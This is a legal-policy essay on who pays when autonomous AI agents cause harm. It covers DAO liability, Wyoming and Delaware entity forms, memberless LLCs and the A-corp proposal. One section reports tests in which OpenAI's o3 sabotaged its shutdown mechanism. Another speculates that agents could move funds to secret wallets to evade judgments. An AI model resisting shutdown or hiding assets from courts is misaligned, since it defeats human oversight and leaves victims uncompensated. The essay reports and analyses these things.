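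Small voters' best protection at present is that nobody has much reason to sue them. Plaintiffs want defendants with money and a known address, and none of these cases made a small voter pay anything. But voters have no legal right to rely on if plaintiffs begin to act differently. A better rule would limit each holder's liability to their share of the votes. Someone with 0.01% of the votes would then owe $5,500 of the $55 million, which is unpleasant but not ruinous. The drawback is that victims could no longer collect the whole amount from one rich partner and would lose the shares of everyone they could not find.

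The effect on voting that Mersinger feared may be the most serious objection in the case of AI agents. Token holders are sometimes the only people left who can pause an agent, lower its spending limit or replace a faulty model. If voting to install a pause button makes them liable for everything the agent does, careful holders will abstain, and the agent will come closer to having nobody in charge. A court could avoid this by considering the purpose of a holder's votes and declining to treat someone as a partner merely because they voted to make the agent safer.

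## The view that existing company law can house the agent

On this view, AI agents need no new law because a registered company has an address and someone with authority to accept legal papers, both of which Ooki DAO lacked. Whoever launches an agent can form a limited liability company (LLC), put the wallet in the company's name and let the agent run the business. The owners of an LLC, called members, do not normally owe its debts. They can write almost any rules into its operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, including a rule that the company does whatever a certain program decides.

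### What registration gives a victim

A registered company is a legal person, so a victim can sue it by name without knowing who launched the AI agent or who holds its tokens. American states also require an LLC to keep a registered agent (the term is unrelated to AI), a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company at a street address in the state. The company continues to exist after its launcher dies, so someone harmed years later can sue it without relying on a claim against the launcher's estate.

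The company's property is also separate from its members' property. If the launcher goes bankrupt, the wallet still belongs to the company, and a company that closes must pay its creditors before its members. These rules help victims only if the launcher transfers the wallet to the company. If the launcher registers a company but keeps the agent's funds outside it, victims can sue the company, but it owns nothing to pay them with.

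Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has made the fullest case for housing software in companies, but he does not claim that a company excuses the person who launched the software. Bayern (2014) explains in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that members of an LLC remain liable for their own wrongs, so a victim could still sue a launcher who carelessly sealed an agent's key. Bayern recognizes that this gives developers little reason to form a company, and suggests that future statutes treat harm by software as the company's wrong and not the developer's. That would encourage registration, but the victim would lose a human defendant and might be left with a company that has no assets.

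### Wyoming's company for DAOs

In 2021 Wyoming created a type of LLC for DAOs, and it has since amended the rules twice. The Wyoming Legislature's *Title 17* allows anyone to form one by signing articles of organization, a short founding document, and filing them with the state. The signer does not have to become a member. The general LLC rules in the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 2* require only one organizer's signature, and a formation service can provide it because "person" in company law includes companies. Founders can live anywhere, and the filing fee was $100 when the law took effect, according to the Wyoming Secretary of State's FAQ for founders, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO)* (2021).

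The articles do not have to name any member. By default, anyone who buys a token that carries a vote or a share of the income becomes a member, so the company may not know who its members are. But it must keep a registered agent in Wyoming for as long as it exists. Wyoming requires registered agents to keep details of a contact person for each company, which a victim could try to obtain by subpoena.

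Most unusually, the articles must give a public identifier, such as a blockchain address, for every smart contract that the company directly uses to run itself. If the founder does not supply one within 30 days, the Secretary of State must dissolve the company. Since 2023 the company has also had to amend its articles when the identifier changes, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*. A victim who knows the company's name can therefore look up its contracts and see what they hold. But if an AI agent keeps its money in an ordinary wallet instead of a smart contract, the articles might not show where the money is.

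The first version of the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* let a company declare itself "algorithmically managed", a phrase it did not define. By default, this put the company's smart contract in charge instead of its members. Gabriel Shapiro, a lawyer who writes as metalex, and Sydney Abualy attacked the phrase in *Wyoming's Legal DAO-saster* while the bill was pending. They argued that people manage every DAO, because a smart contract is a passive script that runs when someone calls it. Members who vote through one are still making the decision, and the code only counts the votes and carries out the result. They wrote that algorithms could not govern anything until autonomous AI evolved. That argument is dated now that an AI agent can choose its own trades, but their complaint about the drafting still holds, because a founder could not have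 known which companies the phrase covered.

Wyoming dropped the category a year later. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) requires the articles to state how far algorithms will manage the company, but it gives management to the members, either alone or together with the smart contracts, so software can no longer be the only manager.

The 2022 act also required that all of a DAO company's smart contracts be changeable, a rule that had previously applied only to algorithmically managed DAO companies. Shapiro and Abualy had called this rule silly, since members could amend the operating agreement to point to a new contract. That would help the members but not a victim, because a new contract does not get money out of an old one that nobody can alter. However, the statute does not specify who must be able to make the change, so a contract that only the AI agent can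 upgrade might comply.

If the articles and the smart contract conflict, the smart contract generally prevails. A promise in the articles that a named person can pause payments is therefore worth little if the code has no pause function.

Under Wyoming's default rule, members owe no fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty and care) to the company or to each other unless the company's founding documents create them (Counsel Stack's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-110*, 2026). This makes it harder for a bankruptcy trustee to recover money for creditors when a company fails, because trustees can sometimes do so by suing the people who ran the company for breaching their duties. Outsiders normally cannot enforce these duties themselves.

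The grounds for dissolution matter most for an AI agent. A DAO company must dissolve if it takes no action for a year, if all its members have withdrawn, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Wyoming added the last two grounds in 2022. Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve the company, and the court must do so if it finds one of these grounds. A person the company owes damages would have a good argument that they are an interested party.

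A sealed-key agent that nobody can instruct or stop therefore has no secure place in a Wyoming DAO company. Harder cases will depend on the meaning of "control", which the statute does not define. A launcher who can cut the power but cannot move the money has some control, though perhaps not enough. Dissolving the company also helps a victim less than it seems to, because the person who then gathers its assets to pay its debts cannot collect the coins without the key.

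These rules bind only companies that choose DAO status. Shapiro and Abualy recommended an ordinary LLC because it has fewer requirements. Someone who wants to launch an agent and leave it entirely alone has even more reason to choose one.

### DAO laws elsewhere

In 2024 Wyoming added a second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, for groups that do not want to form a company. The bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's* (2024), required at least 100 members, so someone launching an agent alone cannot use it. Byrne (2024), in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section*, calls it the first serious attempt to give some of a corporation's protections to blockchain groups that act like corporations but are not. A DUNA can run a business but cannot pay dividends. CoinGeek reports that a judgment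 against a DUNA is not by itself a judgment against a member or administrator. Someone with one vote and $50 of tokens would therefore be much safer in a DUNA than in bZx DAO.

Since 1 July 2026, a person suing a DUNA can serve the papers on its authorized agent or an administrator, or on a member if neither can be served (PolicyRisk, 2026). This rule would have made it much easier for the CFTC to serve Ooki DAO, since it would have needed to find only one member. Alabama and West Virginia passed DUNA laws in spring 2026, according to the newsletter Wyde.

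The table compares Wyoming's two forms with similar ones elsewhere.

| Form | Who must be named or identified? | Are owners identified? | Minimum capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | An organizer and a registered agent; either can be a company | No | None |
| Wyoming DUNA | Nobody, though it can appoint an agent to accept papers | No | None |
| Vermont blockchain-based LLC | An organizer and a registered agent | Not in the articles | None |
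| Tennessee decentralized organization | An organizer and a registered agent | Not in the articles | None |
| Utah DAO | An organizer and a registered agent | No; members can stay anonymous | None |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | A registered agent and the founders, who must prove their identity | Holders of large voting stakes, but not publicly | None |

The Marshall Islands law does the most to identify who is behind an organization, but a victim abroad would need official help to get the names. The United States has no federal register of who owns American companies, because the Treasury exempted them from reporting their owners in March 2025. Since none of these legal forms requires capital, a victim may also win a case against an organization that has no assets. Whether that makes owners careless is a separate dispute.

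### A company with no members

Bayern argues that ordinary LLC law already allows a company that software controls and nobody owns. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the LLC.
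4. The founder withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The software directs an LLC, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself. The LLC can own a wallet, sign contracts, hire people, sue and be sued.

The fourth step depends on a detail of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws. Under the model, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. This rule is not on the model's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern concludes that a founder can override it in the agreement. New York's statute is more explicit, allowing 180 days without members "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, as Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts apply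 the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal affairs.

In case a court insists on members, Bayern offers a version in which two companies own each other:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, as the only member of each.
2. Each adopts an operating agreement that hands its decisions to software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

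Both companies now have a member, and neither has a human member. Corporate law limits this sort of arrangement, because a corporation that is majority-owned by another generally cannot vote its shares in that owner. LLC statutes typically have no such limit, and Bayern adds that neither LLC would need to vote anyway, since the software makes the decisions.

A founder can even keep human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines a founder who pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. The founder then pays 20 of them another small sum to vote no on everything. At most 980 members can vote yes, so no change can pass.

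### Whether courts would allow it

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written several replies to Bayern, argues that the fourth step fails. In Bayern's account, Scherer first points out that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member would no longer be an LLC. Statutes also refer throughout to members and managers who run the company, which suggests that legislators expected somebody to be there. Scherer's broader argument is that a company run by software for nobody is so far from what legislators intended that courts would reject it as absurd.

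Bayern replies that definitions do not override the rules that follow them. New York's rules provide for a period without members, so the definition cannot forbid such a period. Virginia expressly lets an LLC begin with no members, and lawyers use this to create "shelf" companies for later sale. But a shelf company has no members because its business has not started, so Virginia's rule is weak evidence that a legislature would accept a company that trades for decades without any. Bayern concedes that shelf companies are different, and uses them only to show that the law can allow a company with no members.

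Bayern's argument from timing is stronger. A court is unlikely to hear about such a company on the day the founder leaves. Suppose its software buys a house, and the neighbours discover the arrangement eight months later, when the house has risen in value. It is unclear what claim they could bring, or who should get the house if a court dissolved the company. Even after being dissolved, the company would exist while someone settled its affairs, so a victim could still sue it during that time.

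No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Bayern has the better reading of statutes that let an operating agreement replace the time limit. Bayern also claims that American policy is moving towards giving software more authority, and the evidence includes Vermont's blockchain-based LLC, but this claim looks weaker after Wyoming's 2022 amendments. A Wyoming DAO company must dissolve if it has no members or if no natural person controls it. Two DAO companies that owned each other would have members, but they would still have to dissolve because no natural person would control them. Whether the 1,000 powerless strangers would satisfy the rule depends on what control means.

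German law is also less favorable to this view. A GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can lose its only member, for instance by inheriting its own shares. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, reports that a few scholars have thought such a company could continue indefinitely, but most hold that it may exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts that Bayern's construction works but finds it alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, because the state would have no one to imprison. A company also lets software trade and accumulate money without revealing that it is software. States compete for registration fees and do not know who controls the companies they register, so a ban in one state would send founders to another.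 LoPucki wrote, in a passage Bayern quotes, that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the idea.

Bayern's 2019 essay leaves the overall dangers for another time, but answers part of this. People already abuse ordinary LLCs, for example to hide who owns expensive property, and nobody calls the LLC statutes absurd for that reason. A company run by software would still be subject to the law. Regulators could fine it, victims could sue it, and the state could dissolve it.

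But Bayern also explains in the same essay why courts could not prevent such companies. Operating agreements are private, a founder can falsely name a member, and someone facing a lawsuit can rewrite the documents until the case is over. If courts cannot find out who controls a company, the outside control that Bayern relies on is also weak. This supports LoPucki's point that states register companies without knowing who runs them. It does not establish LoPucki's broader prediction about human survival, which needs much more capable software as well as a loophole in company law.

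### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instruction. ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio, according to JBizNews. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, as saying this was the first such case "to the company's knowledge". Manfred's account on X also claimed an employer identification number (a tax number for businesses) and an insured bank account.

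*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, goes further. It states that no human signed the founding documents, but it cites no filing, and the rest of the post gives reasons to doubt this. An applicant for the tax number must name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who controls the company. Manfred also has no passport, and banks must check the identity of the people behind a business account.

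Ohio law raises a similar problem. One or more "persons" must execute the articles, and the company's statutory agent, Ohio's name for a registered agent, must sign an acceptance (Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization*, 2021). Software is not a person, so even if Manfred filled in every box, either the legal signer was a human or a company, or the filing was defective.

The coverage does not identify the signer, Aineko's owner or the person whose documents satisfied the bank. The filing might not show who owns Aineko either, since Ohio does not require the articles to list owners. BlockEden.xyz reports that Conder built ClawBank through a software company in Kent, Ohio. That makes Conder an obvious candidate for all three roles, but it is not proof.

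The Miami Herald describes Meow, a San Francisco startup that also lets AI agents form companies and open bank accounts. The investment firm Archetype explains in *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* that the legal account holder is still a human or a verified company. This suggests that Manfred most likely did the paperwork for a company that a human owns, which is impressive automation but not Bayern's company without members.

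The Ohio registration and the bank account would help a customer whom Manfred cheated. The customer could sue Aineko, deliver the papers to its statutory agent and subpoena the bank for the name of whoever passed its identity checks. If the customer won, they could ask a court to take money from the account. The bank account is more useful than the registration because it should lead to a verified human and to money that a court can reach.

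### What a registered agent owes

A registered agent accepts legal papers for a company and passes them on. It typically charges a modest annual fee and may serve thousands of companies. It does not run or insure the company, owes the victim nothing, and can resign.

If a victim serves papers on the registered agent of a company run only by software, the company normally has 21 days to respond in federal court, and it can appear only through a lawyer. Bayern suggests that the founder could keep a lawyer on retainer from the start, with authority only to defend lawsuits. If nobody has arranged this and the software does not hire a lawyer, the victim wins by default, as the CFTC did against Ooki DAO. The victim then has to collect from a wallet that perhaps nobody can open.

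As a partial remedy, Bayern's 2014 essay proposed that a state register companies run by software if they paid an annual fee, accepted legal papers electronically and satisfied court judgments as a condition of staying in business. The last condition is the most useful to victims, but its effect depends on how much the company would lose if the state dissolved it. An AI agent that needs a bank account or business customers would lose a great deal, while one that earns cryptocurrency from strangers and spends it on computing could keep trading.

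Registration therefore helps most when the company has a human owner or ties to ordinary businesses, and in those cases the victim often has someone else to pursue. Before registering a company, a state could require more, such as a named person who can pause its payments. Delaware's proposed AI company would have a single member responsible for keeping it adequately funded, according to Fortune (2026).

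## The view that the AI needs a legal form of its own

LLC statutes were written for companies with human owners and managers. They do not settle what a company knows or intends when software makes its decisions, and they do not require the company to hold any money. Some officials and scholars therefore want a legal form designed for AI. Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent would manage and someone else would own. Two law professors and a philosopher would eventually require capable AI agents to act through such companies, and they expect the agents to behave well to protect the company's assets. Others would make the agent itself liable, even if it has no owner.

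### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, founder of the firm Norm Ai, announced a plan for the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that could own property, take on debts and be sued, while an AI agent ran its daily business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) gives the example of Luna, an agent that chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff at a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Delaware's choice matters because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026).

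The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that one of its subcommittees was already working on a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test something new under relaxed rules. The resulting draft bill, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June. As of 19 November nobody had introduced it. Lawmakers expect to take it up in January 2027, and its terms may change before then. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

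Under the draft, a Delaware company that wants to form an AIC applies to a committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice. The applicant describes the test and the risks it poses to outsiders, and lists the state rules it wants to be exempt from. The agency that enforces a rule can refuse the exemption, and criminal and consumer protection laws always apply. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and nobody can appeal its decision.

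The applicant must also swear that it can shut the agent down. This excludes agents that nobody can stop, but not every sealed-key agent. An applicant that can cut the agent's power can truthfully take the oath, even if the money then stays locked in the wallet.

The capital rules deal with that problem better. An AIC has a single owner, called its member, who must contribute enough cash or short-term securities to meet a minimum that the Secretary of State will set. The AIC's assets must also exceed its liabilities by more than that minimum. The draft defines cash as money, currency or a balance in a deposit account, which probably excludes cryptocurrency. A court could therefore reach at least some of an AIC's money. The billionaire Mark Cuban proposed something slightly different in April 2026, when he called for a state to let anyone form a company from an AI agent and a stablecoin. Governor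 Matt Meyer answered "On it!" and linked to the sandbox plan, according to Spotlight Delaware.

The AI agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose its member's name and contact details, the liability shield, the date the test ends and how to complain, and it must make clear that Delaware does not endorse it. Someone suing an AIC can serve the papers on a registered agent with a staffed office in the state or, failing that, on the Secretary of State. If Ooki DAO had been an AIC, the CFTC could have served it this way instead of through a chat box.

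The draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals, which limits who can take part. An AIC may test its business only with "counterparties", which must be entities, so a family could not book a holiday through an AIC. But an AIC could still harm individuals it never traded with, such as people whose tokens it took by mistake, and they would have received no warning. Applicants must also be entities, although the part of the draft on company structure would allow an individual to own an AIC. The member would therefore be another company, perhaps an LLC with its own liability shield. That company must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies.

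Each test can last up to 24 months, and the sandbox closes after 30 months. The Secretary of State, or a deputy, can immediately suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved if there are reasonable grounds to believe the participant is breaking the law or harming residents. A creditor can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacks adequate capital. The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless companies because an AIC with no member must dissolve and one AIC cannot own another.

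The provision on intent may help victims most. Courts would presume that an AI agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. Ayres and Balkin propose much the same presumption. A business that lost money because an AIC lied to it could sue the AIC for fraud without finding a human who knew about the lie.

### When the owner of an AIC pays

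The member does not normally owe the AIC's debts. Nor can a victim collect from the member merely by arguing that the AIC was the member's tool or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when the harm occurred. The member can lose this protection in several ways:

- The AIC lacked adequate capital at the time. The victim may then argue that it was the member's tool or agent, but still has to prove it.
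- The member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. This is broader than it sounds, because the draft counts a violation as willful if the violator should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.
- The member allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

The duty to supply capital could accidentally undo the member's liability shield. Suppose an AIC with $300,000 in assets loses a lawsuit for $2 million. Because it now owes more than it has, it is no longer adequately capitalized. The draft requires the member to add enough capital to correct this and allows the AIC's creditors to enforce that duty. Read literally, these provisions would let the victim make the member supply the missing $1.7 million. Yet the draft also provides that a member does not owe the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or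 otherwise" merely for being a member. Members would have almost no shield if a court gave priority to the duty, but giving priority to the shield would remove the duty just when a victim needed it. The legislature ought to decide which provision prevails before it votes.

Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor and blogger, questions whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection. Such doubts are reasonable even if the legislature fixes the capital provisions, because a company has never protected its owner from liability for the owner's own carelessness.

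If the owner of a delivery company carelessly runs over a cyclist while driving its van, both the owner and the company owe the cyclist damages. If a carefully chosen employee had been driving, the liability shield would protect the owner, whose only connection to the accident would be owning the business. Employees are also personally liable for their own wrongdoing. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held that a homebuilder's salesman could be personally liable for misleading buyers, even though he was acting for his employer. Delaware's draft keeps this rule by allowing other law to hold members liable for their own conduct.

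Most shareholders in a large corporation never do anything that could injure its customers, so the shield covers nearly everything they might owe. An AIC's member, by contrast, chooses the agent, decides how much money it controls, and can change its abilities and training. If Lobstar Wilde had held customers' tokens through an AIC, restarting it without checking its records would still have been Pash's own act. Staying away doesn't solve the problem either, because failing to supervise an agent that handles other people's money can itself be careless.

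The shield would still protect the member from the AIC's contract debts, and from liability for accidents that happened even though the member was careful. The economic loss rule often blocks negligence claims by strangers who lose only money, whether or not there is an AIC, so in many such cases tort law would protect a careless member more than company law does. When the member is itself a company, the employee who made the careless decision may be personally liable but unable to pay.

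Whatever the member's position, victims may have to compete with it for the AIC's money, because the draft requires the AIC to reimburse the member for most costs of lawsuits over its role as member.

### Whether Delaware should offer a shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents can already do business on their own and that a ban would fail. They write that if the United States offers agents no legal form that makes them accountable, their business will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, said in June that the bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents' transactions went wrong.

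The argument about moving offshore works best for firms that need American customers, banks and courts. But those firms can already form an ordinary Delaware LLC, let an AI agent make its decisions, and get a liability shield without the minimum capital, activity records or disclosures that an AIC requires. A founder who wants anonymity has even less reason to apply for an AIC. Delaware therefore has to offer something extra to attract anyone, and the draft mainly offers exemptions from state rules and a firmer liability shield.

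The plan's supporters describe that shield differently. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to take part is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. According to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Patibanda-Sanchez has said the state is "not trying to shield liability" but to define where it lands. The draft does define where liability falls more clearly than existing law, but it places it mainly on the AIC, and the shield keeps it there.

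Jenkins objects to any shield, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. The comparison is an exaggeration, because the owner of an AIC must be able to shut the agent down and loses the shield by using it for fraud. But the draft rules out only one business, banking. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz replied that he did not believe a company would do that. It would be up to the committee to reject such an application, and the draft sets no limit on how much harm a test may risk.

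Other critics question whether Delaware is ready. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about outsourcing liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia sees no overall strategy for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, replies that Delaware, where most large companies incorporate, would be irresponsible to ignore the subject.

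Delaware also has its own interests in the outcome. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the program co-wrote the plan with the founder of the firm building it. The Department of State would not tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reported that a congressional oversight committee was asking questions about the project by the end of October.

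These interests make secrecy a more serious problem. Under the draft, Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not cover the records that participants submit to the sandbox's regulators, a provision that Quinn singles out. A plaintiff could still demand an AIC's own records during a lawsuit. But the sandbox is meant to test whether AI-run companies are safe, and outsiders would have to rely largely on the committee's reports.

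### The A-corp

Delaware's draft assumes that everyone will know which AI agent caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect identifying the agent to become difficult. In their opening scenario, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents to look for nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the user's home has been connecting through a defense contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

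Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity connects each AI action to a human who may be responsible for it, much as identity checks connect a bank account to a person. Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units, each pursuing a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty affects the unit that chose the harmful act. They illustrate the need for thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty.

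One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. Its owners would have to be listed in a public record, unlike those of most LLCs. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and sue or be sued. An AI manager would receive a private key, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried a digital certificate made with that key.

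The manager could pass limited powers to other AIs. In the internet example, one copy might receive a token that lets it inspect the network's settings but not change them, and another might receive one that lets it spend up to $100. A bank would check that the token allowed the payment without needing to know which copy had presented it. If the payment was illegal, investigators could follow the signatures from the token to the A-corp and then to its owner.

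An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp could not make that argument, because any act carrying its certificate would be its own. If an intruder tricked the manager into signing a payment, as in the similar case of AIXBT, the A-corp would presumably answer for that payment too.

The owners would have limited liability, so an A-corp's failure would normally cost them only what they had invested. They would remain liable for their own negligence in creating an agent and for any wrong they told it to commit. A court could also make them pay if they had left the A-corp without adequate capital or used it to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to develop such rules aggressively. They would start with limited liability because they think making an owner pay for harm that no human could practically have prevented deters nothing,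 but they would accept more liability for owners, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed it was needed. They may be right about deterrence, but victims need compensation whether or not anyone could have prevented the harm, and vicarious liability already provides it in some cases.

Thin identity is the more convincing half of the proposal. Signed tokens and limited permissions already protect office software and bank transfers, and they would help victims even if AIs never responded to lawsuits. However, a certificate helps only if the people dealing with an agent insist on seeing it. An agent that buys from an anonymous seller with cryptocurrency needs only the key to its wallet. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption will not be enough, so they would eventually have the law require A-corps. They would enforce the requirement where agents need something that governments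 can control, such as computing power or access to American markets.

### Whether agents would guard their money

The argument for thick identity depends on AIs protecting their resources, since an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals. If the A-corp owns these, a judgment against it leaves the agent with less. An agent capable of planning will therefore avoid conduct likely to end in damages, even if it does not care about the law or the victim. For the same reason, the A-corp's manager will share the key only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers choose badly will lose their money and close, and the survivors will behave like single, coherent agents.

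The claim has some support. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the expected penalties change. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown resisted more when told they would never run again. So some models respond to threats to their continued operation. But the experimenters told the models what the consequences would be, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that a sale might be fraudulent and estimate the chance of a lawsuit.

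Lobstar Wilde's behaviour is evidence against the claim. It gave money to strangers who asked for it. Its largest gift was a mistake, and the threat of damages cannot deter an agent from a mistake it does not know it is making, although it might lead a more careful agent to check its balance first. Losing the tokens did not put Lobstar Wilde out of business, since the publicity brought in trading fees. However, this was a public experiment with an early agent, and Arbel and colleagues are mainly concerned with more capable ones.

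A capable agent might still have little reason to protect its assets. If its task ends tomorrow, money it would lose next year does not matter to it. A Delaware AIC in the last week of its test could be in this position, unless its agent cared about what the member received afterwards. An agent with a longer task could protect its resources by moving them to a secret wallet before a court ruled. Competition would not eliminate such agents, because it removes A-corps that lose money, not those that harm people and keep the proceeds. The claim therefore holds only if courts usually find the A-corp responsible and can collect from it.

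Arbel and colleagues answer several objections, including that talk of an AI's goals treats software as a person. They reply that the argument does not require AIs to be conscious, only that their behaviour changes when its consequences change, and that "mere tool" is a poor description of something that makes countless decisions no human considered. This answer is good but incomplete, because the behaviour must also be stable. Their own account of why AIs are hard to identify gives reasons to doubt that it will be, since copies can split, merge and receive new instructions.

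LoPucki objects that companies run by software would mostly serve criminals. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would hinder criminals, because investigators could trace each one to a human owner. That is true when owners register honestly, but a criminal would register a false owner or do without an A-corp. Much therefore depends on how strictly the registry checks identities.

An AI might also create a separate A-corp for each of its copies, so that no single A-corp had much to lose. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, and note that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. A registration fee like Wyoming's $100 would hardly stop a profitable fraud, so their answer depends on requiring each A-corp to hold a substantial minimum of capital.

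### Making the agent itself liable

Some proposals go further and place legal duties on the AI agent. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* gives a technical reason. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, and software that owes no duties cannot commit one. Courts that want to treat a launcher like an employer must therefore pretend that a human did what the agent did. LawAI would prefer the law to deal with AI systems directly. An agent with duties would not need rights, and the launcher could still have to pay.

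In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots could, in the long run, be given a fuller legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund to provide the money.

In 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal personality. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and would let manufacturers avoid responsibility. The European Commission did not propose it, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's new product liability rules place liability on manufacturers instead.

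*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea in a more modest form. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant for practical reasons, rather than as a fact about what an AI is. Lawmakers could grant only part of the bundle, for example by letting an agent make contracts and pay damages without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. This would give courts something to sanction when an agent has no owner, a situation in which Delaware would dissolve the company.

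Maritime law offers a precedent for holding a thing liable. An American court can hear a claim against a ship itself, have marshals seize it, sell it and divide the proceeds among the people it harmed, even if the owner never appears. This works because the ship is in the harbour, where marshals can reach it. If an ownerless agent holds its coins with a key that no person can obtain, a court that declares the agent liable has nothing to seize, even if the agent has legal personality.

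Staked collateral could solve that problem. Before the agent starts work, someone locks money in a smart contract that will pay victims if the agent does harm. Ethereum already uses a version of this. People who confirm its transactions must deposit at least 32 ETH, and they lose part of the deposit if they sign two contradictory versions of the ledger, which the network can prove from the signatures alone.

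Fraud and carelessness are harder to prove automatically, so the contract would need an arbiter with the power to release the deposit. The arbiter could be a court-appointed official, an arbitration firm or a vote of token holders. A known arbiter helps the victim because a court can order the arbiter to release the money. Token holders would be a worse choice if their tokens lost value whenever the agent paid a claim.

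The size of the deposit can also mislead customers. Suppose an agent advertises a $20,000 deposit and makes ten $20,000 deals in the same week. Each customer may believe the deposit covers their whole deal, but it can repay only one of them in full. The contract would have to reserve part of the deposit for each deal or limit how much business the agent could do at once. It should also hold the deposit for some time after the agent stops work, because many victims discover fraud late.

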